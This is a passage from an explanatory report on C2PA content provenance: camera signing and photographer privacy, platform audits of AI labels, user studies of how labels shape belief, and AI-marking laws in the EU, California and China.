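A separate key for each camera limits the damage if a key is stolen, but it can reveal who the photographer is. Suppose a woman posts pictures of police violence anonymously and pictures of her cat under her own name. If her camera signs both with the same key, anyone can see that they came from the same camera. An officer who seizes the camera can take a test picture and compare the certificates. Friedman's design would have made such matching easy, since it put the camera's public key in the border of every picture,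 along with the camera's location once cameras had GPS.

Apple argues that C2PA systems can endanger photographers working in dangerous conditions by tying a picture to a particular device or person. Its own system uses separate keys inside the phones but puts the same Apple signature on every finished picture, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from the same iPhone. Apple can revoke fraudulent pictures without revealing who took them, and the system doesn't need the phone's location. Gregory particularly welcomes this separation of trust from identity.

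A common signature carries some of the same risk as Canon's shared keys, although Apple keeps the key on its servers instead of in its customers' cameras. Photographers also have to rely on those servers for their anonymity, which was another of the developers' objections in InfoQ's summary. Apple's criticism doesn't apply equally to every C2PA device. Particle.news lists anonymous attestation among the Pixel 10's features, which lets a phone prove it is a genuine Pixel without revealing which one.

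### What photographers pay and what newsrooms gain

The work and expense of signing vary a lot between devices:

| Device | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Leica M11-P | Buy the camera, which has the signing chip built in |
| Supported Sony cameras | Buy a license for $24.99 a year |
| Nikon Z6III | Register online and request a certificate (suspended since September 2025) |
| Canon EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Pay for activation |
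| Google Pixel 10 | Nothing |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Turn on Reference mode, then send the picture to Apple's servers |

Sony charges extra for most of the reports that photographers can show to clients. A freelancer who needs 25 reports a month would pay $7.99 a month for them, or $120.87 a year including the license. Both the license and the reports cover only still pictures. Z System User's *Another Big Nikon Firmware Drop* noted that photographers using the Z6III also lost some of the camera's features while signing was on.

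Editing also adds work. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that picture editors routinely crop photographs, adjust the exposure and add captions. These edits are not deceptive, but they change the file, so a newsroom that wants an unbroken record needs software that supports C2PA at every step. A freelancer whose clients never check signatures gains little from the expense and effort.

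A news agency has more to gain because its own photographers can deceive it. Katalov recalls that in 2006 Reuters published a picture of Beirut to which the photographer had added smoke, and that in 2003 a *Los Angeles Times* photographer merged two pictures from Iraq into one. If the publishers had required signed originals, editors could have compared them with the submitted pictures. A reader commenting on Ahmad's *Content Credentials (Probably) Won’t Save Photojournalism* argued that catching this type of fraud is currently the only use of Content Credentials, though an important one, and added that photographers can still stage a scene.

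An agency can also meet all the conditions for a useful signature by itself. It can tell its photographers to sign their pictures, move the files through its own systems, check the signatures and train its editors to act on the results. The public doesn't have to notice anything. The Reuters and AFP tests suggest that the cameras are ready for this, but Canon's account of the Reuters test covers only whether the cameras produced the data reliably, not how long checking took or whether it caught any fakes.

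### Signed pictures on news sites

Few signatures reach the public. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, collects images from news sites and checks them for manifests. As of July 1, 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen passed validation. Of the other two, one file had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate.

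OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, the IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was on the list, 33 years after Friedman imagined publishers authenticating every picture. Four of the images came from the IPTC's own website, so AI pictures from OpenAI may account for more than half of the signed images on the other sites.

If camera makers had signed 0.044% of the images on these sites, a random sample as large as the IPTC's would contain three of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about 5%. The true share is therefore probably lower, though the IPTC doesn't describe its images as a random sample. The IPTC may also have missed some camera-signed photographs, because it records who issued the signing certificate but doesn't yet examine the individual statements in each manifest. For example, a photograph signed by a Canon camera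 and then edited in Photoshop might appear under Adobe.

The crawl also can't show how many photographers signed their work. A picture may leave the camera with a valid manifest and lose it when an editor saves the file in older software or the website makes a smaller copy.

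## What platforms do with credentials

Social networks usually don't sign the pictures their users post or ask anyone else to sign them. But they decide which version of a file viewers receive and what appears beside it, so Content Credentials depend on companies that are free to ignore them. S/MIME had a similar problem with mail servers and mailing lists.

### What happens to an upload

Suppose Ana posts her AI picture of a flooded street on a social network. The file is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and it contains a valid manifest. The network's software typically does three things to it:

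1. It shrinks the picture, for example to 1,080 by 810 pixels. Each new pixel blends about 14 old ones.
2. It compresses the result again, which discards detail that people are unlikely to notice. Even at the original size, this would change most of the file's bytes.
3. It removes the metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, such as the camera model and location. The manifest usually goes too.

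Shrinking or compressing the picture breaks the hard binding. If the network kept the old manifest, a checker would report a mismatch and Ana's genuine photo would look tampered with. Deleting just the location has the same effect, unless the signer left that data out of the hash. Video is harder because platforms make several versions of each clip for different screens and connection speeds, and one hash can't match them all.

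Platforms have ordinary reasons for stripping metadata. Smaller files load faster and cost less to store, and removing location data keeps people from revealing their home address when they post a photo. Many upload systems are also older than C2PA, so their designers had no reason to make an exception for manifests. Manifests raise privacy concerns too. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA, in its own study of potential harms, accepts that people could lose control of personal information. C2PA lets software remove some sensitive details from a manifest, but a platform has to build that step. The IPTC has called on platforms to stop stripping image metadata.

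A platform could instead check the original manifest, make smaller copies, and sign a new manifest for each, as Microsoft's researchers suggested. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons that do this for websites built with Drupal, a free publishing program. One reads the signature on an uploaded image and proposes an AI label, another records the editor's decision, and the third signs the published copies. A social network would have to do the same for every version of every upload, without an editor to review each one.

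### Preserving, reading, labeling and inspecting

A platform that "supports" Content Credentials may do any of four things:

| Behavior | What the platform does | What the viewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving | Publishes the file with a valid manifest, old or new | A file that anyone can check independently |
| Reading | Examines the manifest when the file arrives | Nothing, unless the platform acts on the result |
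| Labeling | Shows a notice such as "AI info" | The platform's conclusion |
| Letting viewers inspect | Shows who signed the file and what they recorded | The details behind the conclusion |

A platform can do some of these without the others. It can read Ana's manifest before it shrinks the picture, save the result and show a label for years after deleting the manifest. Viewers then have to trust the platform. Other platforms read manifests and show nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, acknowledged in 2025 that platforms sometimes used the data only internally.

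Google Photos has a "How this was made" section that lists the companies that signed a file, most recent first, according to a Google help page. YouTube can label a video "Captured with a camera" based on a camera maker's signed record. Google's *Building trust on YouTube* cautions that a video without this label hasn't necessarily been altered, and that someone could get the label by filming a screen.

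### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from that October. The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the video's Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated and named OpenAI as the issuer. It then posted the video on eight platforms using their default settings.

None of the platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

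One clip can't show how often platforms fail to label AI videos, and Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. But TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. According to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, TikTok had also promised that credentials would stay on content after people downloaded it. That promise seems to have applied to AI content made on TikTok, which the Post's test did not cover.

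### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content on their platforms that was made with their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labeling as a work in progress.

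For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. All the platforms except Instagram had improved. The IPTC then worked out which kinds of marking each platform seemed to recognize:

| Platform | Share labeled | Whose content it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
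| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Part of the problem came from the generators. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its website meta.ai, even though it had been on C2PA's steering committee since September 2024. According to the IPTC, Meta AI marked its images with a tag in the ordinary metadata instead. Instagram apparently read that tag but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn read manifests but not the tag. Pinterest read both, but it could not interpret Google's manifests, which used a different version of the standard from OpenAI's.

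LinkedIn's 67% is therefore about what a platform would score by recognizing two of three generators perfectly. If Meta AI had added manifests that LinkedIn could read, LinkedIn might have labeled nearly everything without changing its own software. The IPTC recommends that generators use both methods. The IPTC tag has no signature, though, so anyone can add or delete it, and a label based on it doesn't mean anyone has verified a signature.

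Instagram's result is harder to excuse because, if Meta AI made a third of the 105 images, Instagram missed at least 20 of the 35 from its parent company.

Results also depended on the upload device. A phone app may shrink or convert a picture before sending it, so the platform's servers never receive the manifest. The 2026 audit left out the hardest case, a forger who chooses a generator that doesn't mark its output.

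### The platforms' defense

C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and disclosures by creators, so it doesn't show how many files arrived with a valid signature. It also doesn't show how much AI-generated content TikTok failed to label. If TikTok labeled 3 billion items and missed 6 billion, the result would match its score of about a third in the March audit.

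TikTok (2024) warned that automatic labeling would grow slowly because the system could recognize only files uploaded with credentials. By then, more than 37 million creators had used its manual labeling tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok to start automatically labeling AI-generated content*. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, which gives it a say in the standard. Meta's record suggests that a committee seat is weak evidence of what a company does with credentials on its own platforms.

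Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Instagram displayed its labels over a trillion times, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or once in every 17,000 displays. Few viewers would probably open the full manifest even if platforms let them.

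The companies also cite technical difficulties. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time and that Content Credentials were only one part of its approach. People at a June 2026 event described by Tech Policy Press found C2PA hard to implement because it affects every step between the camera and the reader. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, disagreed that platforms lacked the ability. He told Indicator that "they simply need the will to prioritize it". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and researchers, asked companies to name the specific obstacles and not "oversell capabilities".

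The March audit supports Quinn on reading and labeling, since LinkedIn did both for two of the three generators. Preserving a valid manifest through resizing takes more work, and the technical argument is stronger there.

### Watermarks as a substitute

C2PA's soft bindings are meant to recover lost manifests, but the watermark checks that the public can use mostly don't recover them. When a checker finds Google's SynthID watermark, for example, it reports that AI made or altered the picture. That would be useful for Ana's flood picture, but it wouldn't recover the record of the crop or the software used.

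Such checks have become easier to use. In October 2025, the Post reported that neither OpenAI's detector for Sora videos nor Google's SynthID detector was open to the public. By May 2026, people could check an image for SynthID by uploading it to Google's Gemini app, and Google was adding the check to Chrome and its search engine. The Verge Today's *Google synthid c2pa content credentials ai labelling efforts* adds that the same tools would also look for C2PA records, so people no longer need a separate checker for each. But the viewer still has to suspect a picture and start the check.

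A platform could check every upload for watermarks rather than wait for viewers to do it. Google owns both the SynthID watermark and YouTube, but its failures in Indicator's first audit suggest that a company can have a detector without using it to label content. Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labeled videos when its systems detect significant realistic AI content. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* attributes this to "new internal signals" but doesn't specify whether SynthID is one of them.

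Watermarks on AI images also can't help a news photographer prove that a photograph is genuine after a platform removes its manifest, because the absence of an AI watermark doesn't show that a camera took the picture.

### Who pays and who can block

Signing costs AI companies little and lets them show governments that they have acted. They get much of this benefit even if platforms later discard the manifests. AI companies can also undermine the scheme by leaving some products out. When the Post tested Sora, the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

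Platforms have to do most of the remaining work, since they must read the files, display labels and handle complaints. They also have commercial reasons to keep AI content popular. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* cites an estimate by the video software company Kapwing that more than half of the posts recommended to new TikTok accounts were low-effort AI videos. Meta has invested heavily in AI and built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook. But EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* warns that people may leave Meta's platforms if they can't trust what they see there. A platform has more power than anyone else to block the scheme, because it can delete every signer's manifest and hide the result from every viewer.

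Advertisers have more influence over platforms than viewers do, because advertisers pay the platforms. X, which left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company, is testing automatic labels that explain how a post used AI. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's head of brand safety (keeping advertisements away from content that could embarrass the advertiser) presented the labels at an industry summit in November.

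However, advertisers also use AI and may not want their work labeled. Platforms can require labels because they approve each advertisement before it runs. According to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Billo, TikTok rejects or restricts advertisements that don't disclose their use of AI, and since June Meta has used C2PA data to detect AI content from other companies' tools in advertisements. Google and Yahoo similarly required bulk email senders to use DKIM.

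Honest creators risk having their work mislabeled. Meta softened its "AI info" label in 2024 after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had adjusted with an AI feature (PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024)). gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes a similar problem: users' photographs got the label after they removed a background in Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabeled. The article suggests that Instagram applied the label based on metadata. If so, creators who kept their metadata were worse off than those who deleted it.

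A mistaken label matters more now that Instagram and Facebook have announced, on December 2, 2026, that they will stop recommending realistic AI images, video and audio that creators fail to label. Meta had previously exempted still images from its labeling requirement. Creators can regain their reach by adding a label or successfully appealing, but repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Minor edits and cartoons are exempt. Instagram says that a label won't reduce a post's reach, and it has begun warning creators before they publish a file that contains signs of AI (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

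Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes. In an invented example, creators upload a million unlabeled posts, of which 100,000 are realistic AI content. If Instagram misses half of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900,000, it sends 50,000 correct notices and 9,000 mistaken ones. About 15% of the creators it penalizes have done nothing wrong. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because it has failed to remove so much harmful AI video.

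A manifest offers no benefit to someone who wants to deceive viewers, and it could expose them. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* objects that voluntary disclosure relies on "the one person with the most incentive to lie". Automatic labels reduce that reliance, but much of Instagram's automatic labeling depends on signals in the file that a deceiver can remove.

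YouTube's rules can give creators a reason to remove credentials. If a manifest identifies a video as entirely AI-generated, YouTube adds a label that the creator can't remove. If the creator deletes the manifest before uploading, YouTube may still detect that the video is AI-generated and label it, but the creator can usually change that label unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools.

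## What viewers make of provenance labels

Suppose a platform reads the manifest of Ana's flood picture and displays a label. The label shows where the picture came from, but most viewers probably want to know whether the street flooded. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that even valid credentials can't verify that. In experiments, people often treat a label about origin as a judgment about whether the content is true.

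### Three messages and their misreadings

A provenance label usually carries one of three messages:

| Message | Correct meaning | Common misreading | Where the misreading fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | Software generated or altered the picture | The story is false | A website illustrates a true report with an AI picture |
| Captured with a camera | A camera recorded the scene | The story is true | Someone reposts a photograph of an old flood as today's news |
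| Published by this source | A named organization released the file | The picture is fair and accurate | The organization itself chose a misleading picture |

Stuff, a South African technology site, gives another example for the second row: a fast shutter can catch a politician with an unrepresentative expression. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some of C2PA's advocates have encouraged such misreadings by overstating what the technology can do.

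### AI labels on simulated news posts

The most detailed test of the first message is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in Germany, including teams at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA security research center. The study began with five online focus groups, with 18 participants in total from the US and the EU. Many participants liked the idea of AI labels, but half said they would think worse of content that had one. Few thought of metadata as a way to identify AI images, and some were surprised at how easily anyone can remove it.

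In April 2025, the researchers asked 1,354 other people to judge the claims in 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture. Half of the pictures were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw the label on two-thirds of the AI pictures and one-third of the human-made ones.

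The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Picture | Claim | Correct answers with labels present |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No clear difference |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, doubting claims that had one and believing the rest. The benefit was small. They rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

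Höltervennhoff and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of how well people separate true claims from false ones, regardless of their general tendency to believe or doubt. The labels didn't improve this score, which was 0.47 without them and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. For someone with no tendency either way, that would mean getting about 58% of the answers right instead of 59%.

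Participants kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong, and they were also suspicious of correct labels. In the group with perfect labeling, 67.3% reported noticing unlabeled AI pictures, although there were none. Still, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm to true claims. The researchers could not find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. Most news agencies also don't yet use realistic AI pictures. The harm from false claims with human-made pictures is more worrying, because old or cropped photographs with misleading captions are still a common form of misinformation.

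*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found, in a survey experiment, that a label can lower belief in content without changing much else. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. This result may not carry over to images, because people may be able to judge an argument on its merits but can't judge a picture of an event that way.

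### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

In 2024, photographers complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label, which suggested that their retouched photographs were fake. Meta quickly changed the wording to "AI info" and let users select the label for more details.

The new wording, "AI info", is harder to call false but less informative. It can appear on a photograph with one speck of dust removed or on a generated image of a flood that never happened. It is also unclear whether milder labels reduce belief less. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", shown to different participants, reduced belief by almost exactly the same amount. However, they also cite an American study by Wittenberg and colleagues in which "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". Neither comparison included "AI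 info".

Giving a reason might help honest publishers more than softening the label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it was used to protect someone's privacy than when the publisher said it was used to save money. Even with the privacy explanation, readers trusted the organization less than when it used a photograph.

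### When viewers see the whole record

Adobe Research says independent user studies show that Content Credentials help people judge how trustworthy an image is. The best-known early experiment had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with a claim about each item. They then saw the same feed again with an icon that opened a record of who had made and edited the item.

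The records lowered agreement with false claims by 0.82 to 0.92 points when the images were deceptive composites, which combined parts of several pictures. But about half of the participants saw some records marked "incomplete" or "invalid", and these marks also lowered their agreement with true claims, by 0.45 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.24 when it was invalid.

Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Cropping a genuine photograph in older software can leave its record incomplete, as in Ana's case. Several participants asked for traffic-light colors, in one's words "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure". The researchers warned that such colors would add to the confusion, since a deceptive composite can have a complete and valid record.

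An intact record could also mislead viewers by making a false claim more believable. Agreement with claims about uncomposited entertainment items rose by 0.21 points once the records appeared, but it became no more accurate on average because some of the claims were false. One genuine photograph, for example, showed a meteor passing a volcano but was presented with the claim that the meteor had fallen in.

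The third message, "published by this source", has had the largest test. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway for *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026). Participants saw previews of articles from outlets such as the BBC and The Sun, with one of four amounts of provenance information under the picture. They then rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale.

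| Information under the picture | Gain in trust in the outlet | Gain in the images' credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| All of these, with more detail and a statement on verification | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Outlets that people distrusted gained slightly more than the others. An honest newspaper with a poor reputation could therefore benefit, but presumably so could a dishonest one. The experiment can't show whether people would be fooled by fakes, because it included only stock and editorial photographs. Trattner and colleagues also filled in details that were not public and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants couldn't check any of this, so just seeing details seems to have been enough to raise trust.

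### Who notices, and who looks further

Participants in these experiments had a reason to look at the labels. Feng and colleagues had explained the icon beforehand, and a couple of people said they would have missed it otherwise. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues came closer to ordinary reading in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025). They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some versions had a photo credit or an AI label.

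Afterwards, participants recalled poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. This may be partly because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its pictures. Across all participants, the type of picture made little difference to demand for the newsletter.

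C2PA advises designers to show a small icon first, then offer a summary and finally the full record to people who want more. This keeps the screen uncluttered, but most people will see only the icon, which had the smallest effect on trust in the three-country study and no measurable effect in the US. Not all platforms show even the icon by default. When Young and colleagues posted an AI image with Content Credentials on five platforms in February 2026, LinkedIn displayed the icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the person posting had to choose to add an AI label.

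There is little evidence that people look up provenance records. Instagram users rarely interacted even with AI labels. Adobe's free browser extension for inspecting credentials on any website had about 6,000 users in June 2026, according to ExtScope's *Adobe Content Authenticity*, with no growth over the previous week.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 1,000 images, of which 300 are AI-made, and it never labels a real one. If it labels a third of the AI images, 200 of the 900 unlabeled images are AI-made. That is 22%, not much below the 30% for all images. If it labels 90% of the AI images, only 30 of the 730 unlabeled images are AI-made, or about 4%.

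If *a* is the share of images that are AI-made and *l* is the share of AI-made images that have a label, the chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made is *a*(1 − *l*) / (1 − *al*). Viewers can't calculate this because nobody knows either share for a real feed.

The 4% is also less reassuring than it looks, because people who want to deceive will avoid labels. Suppose 20 of the 300 AI images are deliberate fakes made with generators that leave no mark, and the platform labels 270 of the 280 harmless ones. It has still labeled 90% of the AI images, but deliberate fakes make up 2.7% of the unlabeled images, compared with 2% of all images. An unlabeled image that a viewer trusts is therefore slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake than if the platform had labeled nothing.

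AI generators that leave no provenance data in their files are easy to find. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) checked files from a range of AI tools before uploading them to social media. An image from the company Luma had a visible watermark, which a forger could crop out, but its metadata showed no sign of AI, and the public checkers from OpenAI and Google found nothing in it either.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to deal with. The user controls the software around the model and can skip the step that writes a manifest or adds a watermark. Platforms can't fix this with better labeling, because there is no mark to recover. Some watermarks are built into the model itself, but a skilled user can weaken or remove them by retraining it.

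Honest creators may skip labels too if they expect to lose their audience. The evidence conflicts on whether labels reduce engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which labels did not significantly change reported engagement, while Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* warns that transparency may hurt engagement in the short term.

A missing camera credential is even less informative than a missing AI label, because almost every genuine photograph in the IPTC's collection from news sites had no such credential.

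### Does labeling some fakes make the rest look real?

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real news photographs, and asked whether the event in each picture had taken place. Some participants saw no labels, while the rest saw labels on three of the six AI images.

Labeling an AI image reduced belief in it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on other images raised belief in unlabeled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024, where more belief was justified. For unlabeled AI images it was 0.011, which could be chance. The experiment was too small to establish whether the rise differed between the two kinds of image.

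The effect therefore seems real but small. If both effects stayed the same at any labeling rate, and unlabeled fakes gained the full 0.019, labels would reduce total belief in fakes once platforms labeled more than about 17% of them. Most platforms in Indicator's March 2026 audit labeled more than that, but Instagram labeled only 14%. The real threshold may be lower, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

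Fact-checking labels on headlines have a similar side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which this side effect was about a third as large as the labels' direct effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the side effect persisted even when researchers explained the labeling policy to participants, so a help page about AI labels may not prevent it.

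Labeling every AI image would not solve the problem either. In the German survey of news posts, AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures, and the effect was no smaller when every AI picture was labeled. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for AI labels on headlines, so it may be specific to pictures.

Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also marked true headlines as verified, unmarked headlines no longer gained credibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way. A platform could base such a label on camera signatures, but nearly all genuine photographs would then be left unmarked. The label would also still be correct on an old flood photograph with a false date.

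## Laws that require signing or marking

Social networks have little incentive to preserve Content Credentials, and people who want to deceive benefit from avoiding them. A legal duty could supply the missing incentive. The EU, California and several Asian countries now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and some of these laws also apply to platforms. Governments have required or encouraged the use of digital signatures before, with mixed results.

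### Three earlier mandates

In August 2008, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their domains with DNSSEC by December 2009. Network World reported in January 2010 that about 80% of federal websites had missed the deadline. The order eventually worked. In 2017, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found DNSSEC on about 90% of the popular federal sites it tested. In a 2026 check, Mastiyev found it on only about a third of government domains outside the mandate. But the order covered only the federal government's domains. It didn't require Internet providers to check signatures or private companies to sign their domains, and most domains are still unsigned.

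The US Department of Defense issues email keys on its staff's identity cards and manages their computers, so it can arrange both signing and checking. Its authority covers only its own staff, so it can't make outsiders sign their replies. There seems to be no public count of how much military email is signed.

A 1999 European directive gave some electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones, provided that the signer used a secure device and a certificate that met strict rules, but it didn't require anyone to use them. The European Commission reviewed the directive in 2006 and found that uptake had been slow, partly because banks and other companies had little reason to make their signatures work with anyone else's services. A 2014 regulation, eIDAS, required countries to recognize each other's strongest signatures and publish lists of trusted providers, which made it easier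 to check signatures across borders. Estonia did more to encourage signing. It made identity cards with signing keys compulsory from 2002, and people could use them with both government offices and banks.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and deployers, which use AI systems professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties. Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a way that software can detect, and the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

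Both duties have exceptions. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing that leaves the content substantially unchanged. Deployers don't have to disclose AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They can also label satire and art less prominently.

The duties began on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add marks. That extension has ended, as the Polish technology site iMagazine reported in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Deployers do not have to label old deepfakes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever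 is higher. The EU's AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that defies its orders about systems it supervises.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in June 2026. The IPTC (2026) explains that a provider that signs the code agrees to:

- add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to its output
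- keep existing marks, where feasible, on files that users put into its system
- forbid users to strip marks intentionally
- offer the public a free way to detect its content
- make its detection system work with those of other companies by February 2, 2027

The code doesn't name C2PA, but the IPTC thinks no other technology meets its requirements for signed metadata.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organizations had signed by November 18. Of these, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, with some signing both. The providers' list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple, Midjourney, xAI or Adobe, which helped found C2PA. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

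### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its law in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with a bill called AB 853. The California Legislature (2025) delayed the start until August 2, 2026, to match the EU's date. The amended law takes effect in stages:

| Whom it binds | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI generators with over a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark to images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
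| Websites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks | January 1, 2027 |
| Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect provenance data, tell viewers about it, let them inspect it, and not knowingly remove it | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and other capture devices | Add a hidden mark by default on new models, and let users choose whether to include it | January 1, 2028 |

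The law calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure", a term unrelated to C2PA manifests. The hidden mark must identify the AI system, give the date and time, and include a unique identifier, either directly or through a link, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require marks on text.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that only state authorities can enforce California's law, so a person deceived by an unmarked picture cannot sue under it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, according to Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, whereas a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU. The gap would shrink if a court counted every unmarked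 picture as a separate violation.

No fine under either law appears to have become public by early December 2026. California's rules for AI generators had then been in effect for four months, and the EU's rule had applied to older systems for only a few days.

### China, India and South Korea

China's labeling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata to identify the service and the item. The hidden label doesn't need a digital signature, so someone checking the file can't be sure who wrote the label. The measures forbid anyone to delete or forge labels maliciously.

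China's rules also require platforms to check for the hidden label. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated content. Regulators had begun a campaign against AI abuse, including missing labels, before the measures took effect. In June 2025 they reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, though for many kinds of offense.

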